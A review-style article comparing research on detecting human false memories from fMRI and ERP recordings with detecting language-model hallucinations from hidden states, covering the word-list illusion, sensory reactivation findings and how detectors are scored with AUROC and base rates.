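# Detecting False Memories from Brain Activity and False Answers from a Language Model's Internal States

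## What is a false memory, what is a hallucination, and how is a detector of either judged?

A false memory is a report of remembering something that did not occur in the event a person is trying to recall. A hallucination is a false output that a language model presents as fact. Both errors are often expressed with high confidence, so listeners and readers have little warning. Psychologists have therefore used brain scanners and scalp electrodes, and computer scientists have read the internal activity of language models, to look for signals that might separate these errors from correct answers.

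### The word-list procedure

Thousands of laboratory studies have produced false memories using only lists of words. The psychologist James Deese published the method in 1959, but researchers largely ignored it until *Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995) revived it. One list in that paper is *table, sit, legs, seat, soft, desk, arm, sofa, wood, cushion, rest, stool*. These words are associated with *chair*, which the list leaves out. Psychologists call the missing word the critical lure.

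In the first experiment, Roediger read six such lists aloud to 36 undergraduates, about one word every 1.5 seconds. After each list, the students had two and a half minutes to write down the words they had heard, and were told not to guess. They wrote down the critical lure for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. Wild guessing does not explain this, since all other wrong words together appeared for only 14% of the lists. The students then rated 42 printed words on a scale from 1 (sure the word was new) to 4 (sure it was old, meaning it had been on a list).

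| Type of word | Accepted as old (3 or 4) | Sure it was old (4) | Sure it was new (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied | 86% | 75% | 5% |
| Critical lure | 84% | 58% | 8% |
| Unstudied, weakly related | 21% | near 0 | 44% |
| Unstudied, unrelated | 2% | near 0 | 80% |

The test contained twelve studied words and six critical lures, so about 28% of the "sure it was old" ratings went to words that nobody had read out. In a second experiment, with 24 longer lists, false recall rose to 55%. The students in this experiment also judged whether they *remembered* each word they accepted, meaning that they mentally relived hearing it, or merely *knew* it had been on a list. They said they remembered 72% of the lures they accepted.

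*Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* (Coane, McBride and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that warning people beforehand makes the illusion rarer but does not eliminate it, and that four or five related words are enough to produce it. Some lists produce it much more often than others. Deese found a correlation of .87 between how readily a list's words bring the lure to mind and how often people falsely recall the lure. On one leading account, hearing the related words activates the lure in memory, and people later mistake that activation for a memory of having heard it.

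Confidence is still a useful guide to accuracy in general. In *Applying confidence accuracy characteristic plots to old/new recognition memory experiments*, Tekin, DeSoto and colleagues (2021) note that high confidence has gone with high accuracy in every eyewitness study of adults that used an unbiased lineup. But confidence can mislead on certain items. In *Positive and Negative Correlations Between Confidence and Accuracy for the Same Events*, DeSoto and Roediger (2014) had people study words from semantic categories. Greater confidence went with greater accuracy for the studied words, but the correlation was zero or negative for unstudied words from the same categories. Across 16 experiments with two-choice questions, Koriat (2018) similarly found that confidence rose with accuracy on questions that most people got right, but fell as accuracy rose on questions that most people got wrong.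 Confidence seems to depend on whatever draws people in general toward an answer, and experimenters choose critical lures because they draw people toward the wrong one.

### Hallucination in language models

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. As an example, they asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave the wrong title, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and the wrong year, 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave two other wrong titles and wrongly placed the degree at Harvard and MIT, respectively.

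Part of their explanation is statistical. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn, so a model has little basis for answering questions about those that appear once or never in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, their analysis predicts that the model will give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions right after that training. The other part is about incentives. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who optimize for benchmark scores end up rewarding guesses.

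Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Many apply the word to output that conflicts with a text the model was given, as well as to false statements about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) opens with an example in which these two standards conflict. A model reads a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The answer is true, but it contradicts the passage.

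Researchers also disagree about whether a wrong answer counts as a hallucination when it openly expresses uncertainty, and this disagreement matters more for detection. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that it should not count. They audited 91 papers on hallucination and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. If unsure answers count, a detector can score well by flagging those that begin "I am not sure, but maybe", which any reader could spot without a detector.

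The word-list illusion is a poor model of hallucination, because language models are much less prone to it than people are. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of critical lures and 5.3% of other unstudied words, while two smaller open-weight models accepted no lures. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on lists for which people accept about 70% of the lures. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters accepted about 20%, while the largest model in each of the three families accepted between 0% and 1.1%. In these tests, the model still has the whole list in its input. The comparison with human memory is more interesting when a model answers a question about somebody's dissertation with no document to consult, because it then has only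 what training left in its parameters.

### What the instruments record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen. When neurons become more active, the body sends them more oxygenated blood than they use, and the scanner detects the change because hemoglobin has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen. The image consists of small cubes called voxels, typically two or three millimeters on a side, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. The response peaks roughly five seconds after its trigger, so responses to events a second apart blur together. Because the signal has no natural zero, researchers compare conditions, for instance by subtracting activity during accepted lures from activity during accepted studied words. Some look for a difference in the regions that process sight and sound, hypothesizing that true memories re-engage them more than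 false ones do. Others train a pattern classifier, an algorithm that learns to distinguish conditions using activity across many voxels.

Electrodes on the scalp record voltages of a few millionths of a volt, which arise when large groups of similarly oriented neurons in the cortex receive input at the same moment. The recordings show when this activity occurs to within about a millisecond, but they show where it occurs much less precisely because the skull smears the signal. The response to a single word is usually smaller than the brain's ongoing background activity, so researchers align the recordings from many trials to the moment each word appeared and average them to get an event-related potential (ERP). Averaging reduces unrelated background activity by a factor equal to the square root of the number of trials, or about seven for fifty trials. But a reliable difference between two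 such averages may still be of little use for classifying any one memory.

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a 20-token answer produces about 2.6 million numbers. Each layer updates the vectors using those of earlier tokens, and the last layer's vector determines the probabilities for the next token. Anyone who has the model's weights can copy these vectors without instrument noise and rerun the same question as often as they like. Users of a closed commercial model generally can't access them. The numbers come without labels, so researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from them whether an answer is false.

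### Scoring a detector

The detector is meant to find errors, so a positive case here is a false memory or a hallucination, and a negative case is a true memory or a correct answer. The hit rate *H* is the share of errors that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate *F* is the share of correct items that it flags. Psychologists who study memory use "hit rate" differently, to mean the share of studied words that a person accepts as studied. The 86% in the table above is a hit rate in the psychologists' sense.

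Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more errors and also raises more false alarms. Plotting *H* against *F* at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. This equals the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

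$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{+} > s_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{+} = s_{-})$$

Here $s_{+}$ is the score of a randomly chosen error and $s_{-}$ is the score of a randomly chosen correct item. A detector that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

The table from Roediger and McDermott's first experiment lets us score a simple detector that uses only the students' ratings and treats a word as more suspect the less sure they were that it was old. Pooled over all students, its AUROC is about 0.96 for telling unrelated words from studied words, but about 0.58 for telling critical lures from studied words. Leaving out the words that students rejected, so that only claimed memories remain, changes the figure for lures to 0.59. A brain measurement has to beat that low figure to be worth using.

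Neither AUROC nor the two rates depend on how common errors are, but the usefulness of a flag does. If *b* is the base rate, the share of all items that are errors, then the share of flagged items that are really false is

$$\text{share really false} = \frac{bH}{bH + (1-b)F}$$

Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct items. If half of all items are errors, 89% of its flags are right. If only 5% are errors, 30% of its flags are right, and if 1% are errors, about 7% are. Experimenters set this base rate when they decide how many lures to put on a test, but nobody sets it for a witness's testimony or a chatbot's answers, and it is often unknown.

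### What an internal measurement would have to add

A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still add nothing to people's own reports of how sure they are. The students in the first experiment were on average slightly less sure of the lures than of the studied words (3.3 against 3.6 on the four-point scale). A brain signal that only tracked confidence would therefore separate the two a little, but an experimenter could get the same information by asking the students how sure they were.

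One remedy is to hold confidence fixed. Among the words that students rated "sure it was old", confidence has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because every rating is the same, so a higher AUROC from a scan reflects information that the ratings lack. The counterpart for language models is the high-certainty hallucination, a false answer whose output confidence exceeds a set threshold. Output confidence here means certainty computed from the model's output probabilities or from agreement among its sampled answers. In both fields, the question is whether an internal measurement adds information beyond the person's rating or the model's output confidence.

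Early evidence suggests that a model's internal states can help reveal errors that it repeats consistently. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two open models, paying particular attention to answers that stayed wrong, with no expression of doubt, however the researchers rephrased the question. Among the methods that estimate uncertainty, those that read internal states were better at catching these persistent errors than those that relied on the answer's wording or on consistency across samples. However, each group contained only a handful of methods. When the instructions invited the models to say they didn't know, the seven uncertainty-based detectors together missed about half of the persistent errors that remained.

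Judging by a model's internal states can also be less accurate than judging by its answers. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) reports a word-list experiment in which the language models never accepted a critical lure, even though the lures were indistinguishable from studied words in the geometry of the hidden states.

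## Do true memories reactivate the senses more than false ones?

The sensory reactivation hypothesis is that true memories reactivate sensory brain regions more than false memories do. If this is right, a brain scan could show a difference between a studied word and a critical lure even when a person is equally sure they studied both.

Two findings together suggest that true memories should reactivate the senses more than false ones. People who rate their memories for sensory detail, such as the sound of a speaker's voice, give higher ratings on average to true memories than to false ones. Remembering also appears to reuse some of the cortex involved in the original perception, with auditory regions becoming active when people remember sounds and visual regions when they remember pictures. Remembering a critical lure should therefore produce less activity in those regions than remembering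 a studied word, because the lure was never presented and has no original sound or printed form to recall.

Early evidence came from a 1996 study in which the psychologist Daniel Schacter and colleagues tested people's memory for spoken word lists during positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer. As Gonsalves and Paller recount in *Mistaken Memories*, auditory cortex was more active during true memories of heard words than during false ones. In later experiments with similar lists, however, the difference seemed to depend on the format of the recognition test, as Slotnick and Schacter (2004) noted in *A sensory signature that distinguishes true from false memories*.

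### Early visual cortex and the problem of priming

Slotnick and Schacter moved the test to vision, where researchers better understand the order of processing. Anatomists divide the cortex into numbered Brodmann areas (BA). BA17, also called V1, is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Together with neighboring BA18, it makes up early visual cortex. Later areas, including BA19 and BA37, respond more to whole objects.

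In each of three rounds, participants studied 144 abstract shapes, made up of 16 sets of nine variations on a form. Each shape appeared alone for 2.5 seconds, to the left or right of center, and participants tried to remember both the shape and its side. They then saw 96 shapes in the middle of the screen. A third of these were studied shapes, a third were new variations from the studied sets, and a third resembled none of the studied shapes. The new variations (the "related shapes") served the same purpose as critical lures in a word list. Fourteen Harvard undergraduates took part, and the analysis covers twelve, because the other two responded to few items and performed at chance.

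The illusion worked. Participants accepted 64% of the studied shapes as old, 56% of the related shapes and 26% of the unrelated ones. They also chose "sure" over "unsure" about equally often for studied and related shapes (48% and 46%), and they were about equally good at naming the correct side (74% and 73%). An experimenter who had only these ratings would have had almost nothing to go on. Activity in the visual areas looked like this:

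| Comparison | BA17 and BA18 (early) | BA19 and BA37 (late) |
|---|---|---|
| Studied shapes accepted as old, against related shapes accepted as old | Stronger for studied shapes | Similar |
| Studied shapes accepted as old, against studied shapes rejected as new | Similar | Stronger for accepted shapes |

Early visual cortex therefore separated true from false memories, as the hypothesis predicted, and a difference in confidence is unlikely to explain this. But it responded about as strongly to studied shapes that people failed to recognize as to those they recognized. If the activity came from people picturing the shape again, it should have been weaker when they failed to recognize it. Slotnick and Schacter concluded that the activity probably reflected repetition priming, an unconscious form of memory in which the brain processes a stimulus differently the second time it appears. Activity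 in the late visual areas was more consistent with conscious recognition, since it tracked whether people answered "old", rightly or wrongly.

Slotnick and Schacter addressed two objections to the priming account. The first was that some of the missed shapes might have left weak conscious memories that fell just short of an "old" response. To check, they separated confident misses from unsure ones and found similar early visual activity in both. This evidence is weak because only eight participants had enough trials for the check in the main experiment and seven in a follow-up, and the activity was significantly greater than for unrelated shapes only when they combined the two results.

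The other objection is that priming with familiar objects usually lowers brain activity. Slotnick and Schacter replied that earlier experiments with unfamiliar faces and novel line drawings had found increases, and that their abstract shapes were more like those stimuli. The follow-up experiment, with twelve new participants and many more recognized shapes per person, reproduced the split between early and late areas. But it included no related shapes, so it could not test whether the difference between true and false memories would replicate.

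Even if the signal comes from priming, it could still help detect errors, because a detector does not need the person to be aware of what it measures. A response to shapes the person has seen before could in principle reveal that a related shape was new, even when the person insisted otherwise. An unconscious signal has an advantage over a conscious one here, because the person's confidence is less likely to reflect it already. The drawback is that the examiner has to show the person the original item again, which can't be done when someone describes a robbery from memory. Priming depends heavily on how closely the test item matches the studied one, and Slotnick and Schacter pointed out that earlier experiments in which people studied pictures but saw only words at the test had found no reactivation in early visual cortex.

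One way to rule out priming is to leave the remembered feature out of the test. Karanian and Slotnick (2017), in *False memories for shape activate the lateral occipital complex*, did this with fourteen students. The students studied colored shapes, some intact and some with their pixels scrambled, and each shape in a run had a different color. At the test, they saw only a plain colored disk and said whether the item of that color had been intact or scrambled. The disk carried no information about shape, so any shape-related activity had to come from the student.

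The region of interest was the lateral occipital complex, an area toward the side of the visual cortex that responds to object shapes. Parts of it were more active for true memories of intact shapes than for false ones. This difference supports the sensory reactivation hypothesis, and priming of the shape can't explain it.

But false memories activated the region too. When students answered "intact" about an item that had been scrambled, parts of the lateral occipital complex were more active than when they correctly answered "scrambled". No intact shape in that color had appeared in the run, so there was no earlier perception of one to reactivate. The areas activated by true and false memories overlapped by only 27 cubic millimeters, and some areas farther back responded only during true memories. Still, the result contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis, that false memories don't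 activate sensory cortex.

Karanian and Slotnick present their finding as an exception to a large body of evidence. They cite three earlier studies in which true memories produced more V1 activity than false ones, and eleven in which false memories produced no detectable V1 activity. Three other studies did find V1 activity during false memories. Karanian and Slotnick attribute it to priming in two of them, including Slotnick and Schacter's experiment, and to visual imagery in the third. The eleven null results are weaker evidence than they seem, because an experiment with about a dozen participants can easily miss a modest effect.

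A newer experiment makes a stronger case that early visual cortex takes part in remembering. In *Early Visual Cortex Supports One-Shot Episodic Memory via Spatially Tuned Reactivation*, nineteen people saw each object once, away from the center of their gaze. V1 and its neighboring areas contain a map of the visual field, so researchers can tell which part of the scene each patch of cortex represents. When people later recognized or recalled an object, activity was concentrated at the place on the map where the object had first appeared, even though the researchers never asked about location in the recognition test. In a published review of the paper, one peer reviewer singled out a comparison of remembered with forgotten objects, which linked this spatial response to performance. The kind of priming that Slotnick and Schacter described would not produce this link, because it is equal for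 recognized and missed shapes.

This is good evidence for the premise of the sensory reactivation hypothesis, that a true memory of a single event can reactivate early visual cortex. Testing the hypothesis itself requires comparing correct memories with false ones. Someone who confidently recalled an object on the left when it had appeared on the right might show activity corresponding to the true location, the believed one, or neither. A researcher could use the scan to correct the person only if the activity matched the true location.

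### The medial temporal lobe

Some of the evidence comes from the medial temporal lobe rather than sensory cortex proper. This region, on the inner side of each temporal lobe, contains the hippocampus and the surrounding cortex, including the parahippocampal gyrus. Damage to it on both sides can severely impair memory for events. In early scans of the word-list illusion, the region responded equally to studied words and critical lures.

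Cabeza, Rao and colleagues (2001), in *Can medial temporal lobe regions distinguish true from false?*, suspected that the lists in those experiments had given people too few sensory details to store, because a single voice had read every word. Their own twelve participants watched a videotape of a man and a woman taking turns reading lists, and had to remember who had read each word. In the scanner they then judged 36 studied words, 36 unstudied but closely related words and 36 unrelated words. They accepted 88% of the studied words, 80% of the related words and 12% of the unrelated words as studied.

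The hippocampus on both sides was more active for studied and related words than for unrelated ones, and its activity did not differ between the first two. The left parahippocampal gyrus was more active for studied words than for related words, and no more active for related words than for unrelated ones. Cabeza and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus had recovered meaning, which related words share with the studied list, while the parahippocampal gyrus had recovered perceptual detail, which related words lack. This would explain how people can feel certain that they studied a related word, yet rate their memory of it as poorer in sensory detail than their memory of a studied word.

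The data behind the parahippocampal half of this account are not very strong. Cabeza and colleagues set a lower statistical threshold for the medial temporal lobe (a *t* value of 3.8) than for the rest of the brain (4.5), and the parahippocampal peak, at 4.1, passed only the lower one. A lower threshold is defensible for a region chosen in advance. But they then measured the size of the effect in that cluster using the same data they had used to select it, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

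The sensory interpretation is also indirect. Neither auditory nor visual cortex was among the regions that responded more to studied words than to related ones, although participants had both heard and watched the speakers. The parahippocampal gyrus receives a lot of sensory input but is not a sensory area, and Cabeza and colleagues acknowledged that its activity might have reflected some other difference between the two kinds of word. One such difference may have been ease, since participants responded to studied words about 160 milliseconds faster than to related words. They answered only "old" or "new" in this test, so the experiment can't show whether the brain difference would remain among answers given with equal confidence.

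Kim and Cabeza later gave people a recognition test with confidence ratings for words from short lists of category members, according to their abstract, which Bownds (2007) reproduced in *Distinguishing true versus illusory*. High confidence in true memories was associated with activity in the medial temporal lobe, and high confidence in false memories with activity in frontal and parietal regions. Among memories held with high confidence, only medial temporal regions were more active for true memories than for false ones, and only frontoparietal regions were more active for false memories than for true ones.

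This comparison is more relevant to building a detector than a comparison of all accepted items, because it holds confidence fixed. But it gives little support to the idea that true memories reactivate the senses more than false ones. The regions that were more active for true memories were memory structures, and the clearest sign of a false memory was extra activity in regions that researchers often associate with evaluating what comes to mind.

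### Truth or source?

Word-list experiments compare memory for words people heard with memory for words nobody presented. Witnesses can make a different error, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. They see an event, then hear or read an inaccurate account of it, and later remember a detail from the account as though they had seen it.

In *Imaging the reconstruction of true and false memories using sensory reactivation and the misinformation paradigms* (Stark, Okado and Loftus, 2010), participants saw the true details in a series of photographs and then heard false ones in a narrative that described some of the photographs' details wrongly. They then answered questions about the photographs in an fMRI scanner. Brain activity during true and false memories was similar overall but differed in early sensory cortex. *False memories in forensic psychology* (Pérez-Mata and Diges,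 2024) reports that details people had seen engaged visual areas BA17 and BA18, while details suggested by the narrative engaged the left superior temporal cortex (BA22 and BA42), which processes sound. Both differences were modest, and *An overview of the neuro-cognitive processes* (Straube, 2012) describes them as "somewhat more" activation.

The study's design created the link between visual activity and true memories, and between auditory activity and false ones. Every true detail in question came from the photographs, and every false one came from the narrative. If the researchers had shown doctored photographs and then played an accurate spoken correction, visual activity would presumably have accompanied the false memories and auditory activity the true ones. An investigator could therefore use these signals to detect false memories only by knowing in advance that the truth had come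 through one sense and the error through the other. That is seldom clear outside the laboratory, where a witness may have heard a real gunshot or seen the wrong man's photograph on the news.

Other experiments suggest that sensory activity can also accompany things a person never perceived. The signal therefore doesn't seem to mark only how information arrived, although that description is closer to the evidence than saying it marks truth. In *Neural processing associated with true and false memory retrieval* (Okado and Stark, 2003), participants saw pictures of some objects and only imagined others. According to Karanian and Slotnick, V1 was more active when participants wrongly claimed to have seen an object they had only imagined than when they correctly rejected a new word. True memories still produced more early visual activity than false ones, but the false memories also followed a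 visual experience, which participants had created by imagining the objects. The students who remembered scrambled shapes as intact are a similar case.

The signal also changes with what people are trying to retrieve. Karanian, Rabb and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting memory from misinformation*, showed 65 people a silent video of a crime, tested their memory of it, and then played them an audio narrative with some false details. The participants then took a final memory test about the video in the scanner. One group was warned before hearing the narrative that it might be unreliable, another was warned only afterward, and a third was not warned.

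Both warnings raised accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points on questions about details that the narrative had falsified, and the timing of the warning made no reliable difference. Warned participants showed more activity than unwarned participants in the left occipital cortex (BA18) during correct answers, and less activity in the right primary auditory cortex (BA41) during questions about falsified details.

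The group that received the late warning had heard the same narrative under the same conditions as the unwarned group, so the false details had entered their memories in the same way. Yet a brief warning afterward reduced their auditory response during the test. The sensory activity therefore can't be fixed when a memory forms. It seems to depend on which source a person consults while answering. Karanian and colleagues can't tell whether the activity reflects success in retrieving a detail or only the attempt.

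Brain activity did predict accuracy to some extent. People with more occipital activity during correct answers did better on the questions about falsified details (a correlation of .31), and people with more auditory activity during those questions did worse (−.35). Each correlation accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between people. Both compare averages between people, and the auditory measure combined right and wrong answers to those questions, so neither shows that brain activity can identify which of a person's answers are wrong.

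In the experiment, warnings changed sensory activity but had no statistically significant effect on confidence ratings in the scanner. This hints that sensory activity carries information beyond what people report about their own certainty, but only hints at it, because the rating scale in the scanner was coarser than the one in an earlier experiment outside it, where warnings did lower confidence on some questions.

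Whether people see or hear the test also matters. UC Irvine's *How false memories are made* describes an experiment in which 59 people saw or heard a list of words and, ten minutes later, saw or heard the words of a memory test. They made the most errors when they had heard the list and then saw the test words. Three brain mechanisms accompanied the higher error rate, including weaker signals of true memory in the visual cortex and reduced monitoring. This is what one would expect if the printed word failed to match any visual trace of the original. A detector could therefore flag a true memory of something heard as suspect merely because the question was in print.

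### How well the pattern holds up across studies

*Evidence of memory from brain data*, which considers whether courts could use such data, quotes a review of the imaging literature that called "considerable overlap" in brain activity between true and false memories a "ubiquitous" finding. Many studies also report stronger sensory activity for true memories, but the article describes the overall support for this difference as mixed.

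*The parietal memory network activates similarly* (2017) used word lists to compare brain activity for studied words and critical lures that people accepted, and for lures that they correctly rejected. The parietal memory network, a set of parietal regions, responded about equally to both kinds of accepted words and less to the rejected lures. Its activity followed whether a word *felt* old, so measuring it would only show what the person had already reported.

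The most systematic attempt to combine the evidence is *Event-related fMRI studies of false memory* (Kurkela and Dennis, 2016), a meta-analysis of 28 fMRI studies. It used activation likelihood estimation, which takes the coordinates of the activity peaks each study reports, replaces each peak with a probability distribution to allow for uncertainty about its position, and finds where distributions from different studies overlap more than expected by chance. This method uses the location of effects and largely ignores their size.

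False remembering repeatedly involved the medial superior frontal gyrus, the left precentral gyrus and the left inferior parietal cortex, none of which is a visual or auditory area. Clusters in the inferior and middle occipital gyri, which process vision, appeared only in analyses that used true memories as the baseline or that were limited to lures that physically resembled studied items. Because this visual effect depends so much on the comparison and materials used, it would make a poor general-purpose marker.

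The meta-analysis does not directly test the sensory reactivation hypothesis. It mapped activity associated with false memories, so it could easily miss a region that responded only to true ones. The visual clusters don't support the hypothesis either, because they show visual cortex taking part in false remembering. No analysis found a common cluster in the medial temporal lobe, which raises doubts about how reliably false memories engage the hippocampus in the way Cabeza and colleagues observed. This result has less bearing on the parahippocampal gyrus, where the claim was that *true* memories produced the extra activity.

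Later papers sometimes make these results sound more consistent than they were. In *Disentangling False Memories*, Pavela, Haldeman and Legault-Wittmeyer (2025) write that Kurkela and Dennis found reliable activity in both hippocampi for both true and false memories, but the abstract of the meta-analysis reports no common cluster anywhere in the medial temporal lobe.

The hypothesis may also apply only to some kinds of memory test. *Dynamics of working memory process revealed by independent component analysis* reports that in a short-term memory experiment, visual networks became less active during retrieval in every condition, whether people's answers were right or wrong. True recognition was associated with activity in frontal and parietal networks. Remembering something for a few seconds may not require the brain to rebuild it from a stored trace, so this result does not refute the findings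 on longer-term memory, but it limits how widely they apply.

Pavela and colleagues studied anatomy instead of activity, using pooled scans of 61 adults from two earlier experiments. They compared the thickness of the cortex in selected regions with how well each person distinguished studied items from false ones. People who did this better tended to have a thicker cortex at the right occipital pole, which contains part of V1, and in the left middle frontal gyrus, but a thinner cortex in the middle occipital gyrus and in the supramarginal gyrus of the parietal lobe.

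The contrast within the visual system loosely resembles the one between early and late areas in Slotnick and Schacter's experiment, but it is weak evidence for the same mechanism. The two groups in the pooled sample did different memory tasks and had different average ages (37 and 23), which complicates any correlation across them. A more basic problem is that a person's cortex is equally thick whether they are remembering something that happened or something that did not, so its thickness could not identify which of their memories are false. At best it could help predict who is prone to false memories.

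## Do electrical recordings separate true from false memories?

People take about a second and a half to decide that they studied a word. An fMRI scanner is too slow to follow that decision, but scalp electrodes can distinguish its start from its end. True and false memories might begin with the same sense of recognition and diverge only when the person retrieves details or checks them. Event-related potentials (ERPs), which are recorded with these electrodes, could reveal such a difference when an fMRI scan would miss it.

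### Three differences between old and new words

When people correctly accept studied words, the average voltage over much of the scalp is more positive than when they correctly reject new ones. Pérez-Mata and Diges divide this difference, known as the old/new effect, into three parts:

| Effect | Time after the word appears | Place on the scalp | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early frontal (FN400) | About 300–500 ms | Front, near the midline | Familiarity: the word feels old |
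| Parietal | About 400–800 ms | Toward the back, often stronger on the left | Recollection: the person retrieves details of having studied it |
| Late right frontal | From about 800 ms, sometimes until 1,900 ms | Front right | Checking what came to mind |

Some of the evidence for separating familiarity from recollection comes from lures that closely resemble studied words. In *Brain potentials of recollection and familiarity*, Curran (2000) tested people on words they had studied and on studied words switched between singular and plural, such as *cups* for someone who had studied *cup*. A switched word feels familiar, and people can tell it is new only if they remember the exact form. The early frontal effect varied with familiarity, and the parietal effect varied with recollection. *ERP correlates of recognition memory* (Wolk and colleagues, 2006) lists several other experiments in which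 the early response was about the same for studied items and similar lures. The parietal effect is also usually larger when people say they remember a word than when they say they merely know it was there (Curran and Cleary, 2003).

Researchers still disagree about what the early effect means. According to Sokolovič and Hofmann (2024), in *Mnemonic vs. Executive Contributions to the N400*, some see it as an ordinary response to a word's meaning, which also occurs outside memory tests, while others have found that familiarity contributes separately. The effect also becomes more positive when people demand more evidence before they answer "old". A cutoff that suits a cautious person might therefore be wrong for a less cautious one, even if their memories were equally good.

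On the standard account, a critical lure should produce a normal early effect because it fits the theme of the list, but a weaker parietal effect because the person has no event to recollect. The parietal effect should therefore distinguish false memories from true ones.

### The word-list experiments

The early effect behaves as predicted, so it can't be used to detect false memories. *Brain Potentials Reflect Behavioral Differences in True and False Recognition* (Curran, Schacter and colleagues, 2001) found no reliable early difference between true and false recognition. In *Memory Distortion and Its Avoidance* (Cadavid and Beato, 2016), the effect appeared for studied words, for lures that people accepted and for lures that they correctly rejected. It reflects a lure's resemblance to the list, regardless of whether the person accepts the lure.

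Results for the two later effects are harder to reconcile. Curran and colleagues split their participants at the median into good and poor performers, according to how well they told studied words from similar lures. Goldmann, Sullivan and colleagues (2003), in *Late frontal brain potentials distinguish true and false recognition*, replaced words with color photographs from various categories. The table compares items that people accepted as old:

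| Experiment | Parietal effect | Late frontal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Curran and colleagues, good performers | Similar for true and false | Present for both |
| Curran and colleagues, poor performers | Larger for true | Absent |
| Cadavid and Beato | Similar for true and false | Similar for true and false |
| Goldmann and colleagues | Similar for true and false | Larger for false |

In most of these comparisons, the parietal effect does not separate true from false memories. It does separate lures that people accept from lures they reject. Cadavid and Beato found it only for accepted lures, and Goldmann and colleagues found it was larger for accepted lures than for rejected ones. This makes sense if the effect accompanies the *experience* of recollecting something. The students in Roediger and McDermott's study reported that experience for most of the lures they accepted, so a signal of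 it should also appear for most false memories and would add little to what the person has already reported.

The late frontal result from the photographs looks more promising, because false memories produced a larger response than true ones. But the response was also larger for lures that people correctly rejected and for studied photographs that they missed. People might hesitate in all three cases, so the effect may reflect the difficulty of the decision, and it might not separate true from false memories when people are equally confident in both. In Cadavid and Beato's experiment, by contrast, the late effect was similar for true and false recognition and absent for rejected lures, so it followed whether people said they recognized an item.

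Differences between people complicate the use of these signals further. In Curran and colleagues' experiment, parietal responses distinguished studied words from lures only in the *poor* performers, which is odd because they were worse at telling the words apart themselves. Nessler, Mecklinger and Penney (2001), in *Event related brain potentials and illusory memories*, found roughly the opposite using words from semantic categories. According to Curran and Cleary, people in that study with low rates of false recognition showed larger differences between true and false recognition. The two groupings are not quite the same, because someone who rarely answers "old" to anything will have a low false recognition rate without being good at telling words apart. Still, an examiner using these signals would have to know which kind of person they were testing, and the literature doesn't agree on which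 kind gives the clearer signal.

Pérez-Mata and Diges conclude that the ERP findings are inconsistent for all three effects, and less consistent than people's behavior and descriptions of their memories. They attribute part of this to differences in the materials and in how researchers present the lists and record and analyze the signals. One experiment they review varied whether people heard or read the list before a printed test. Reading the list, which matched the format of the test, made no detectable difference to the early or parietal effect, but it increased the late frontal effect for both true and false recognition.

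### How the order of the test changes the answer

Johnson, Nolde and colleagues (1997), in *The Similarity of Brain Activity Associated with True and False Recognition Memory*, showed that the difference in brain activity between true and false memories can depend on the order of the test words. They were responding to the 1996 PET study of spoken word lists. PET is so slow that the experimenters had to group the test words by type, with studied words in one scan and lures in another. Memory tests outside the scanner normally mix them.

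Eighteen people heard 24 lists of ten words, then took a printed test with 72 studied words, 24 critical lures and 48 new words. Nine of them saw the test words in blocks of twelve of the same type, and the other nine saw the types mixed together. The two groups accepted lures at similar rates. The blocked group accepted 66% of studied words and 67% of lures, and the mixed group accepted 61% and 70%.

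The ERPs, however, differed between the tests. In the blocked test, accepted studied words produced a more positive voltage than accepted lures, especially toward the front of the head. Between 775 and 1,500 milliseconds, the averages at the foremost electrodes were 7.7 microvolts for studied words and 5.4 for lures in the blocked test, compared with 5.7 and 5.8 in the mixed test. In the earlier part of the response, the researchers also found a significant interaction between test format, word type and scalp position, so the contrast between the groups does not rest only on one result being significant and the other not.

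Johnson and colleagues attribute this to what people look for in memory. In a mixed test, some words feel much more familiar than others, so people can answer largely by familiarity. In a block of only lures, every word feels about equally familiar, so people have to search for something else, such as the sound of the word on the tape. On this view, brain activity during a memory test depends on how someone searches their memory as well as on what is stored there.

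Johnson and colleagues also looked at an electrode over the left side of the head, near the region where the PET study had found a difference between true and false memories. In the blocked test, the lures that people correctly rejected stood out there, while accepted lures looked more like studied words. A PET scan of a block of lures combines both kinds of response, so the original difference may have come largely from the correctly rejected lures. The team calls this finding tentative because there were few rejected lures to average and the comparisons narrowly missed significance.

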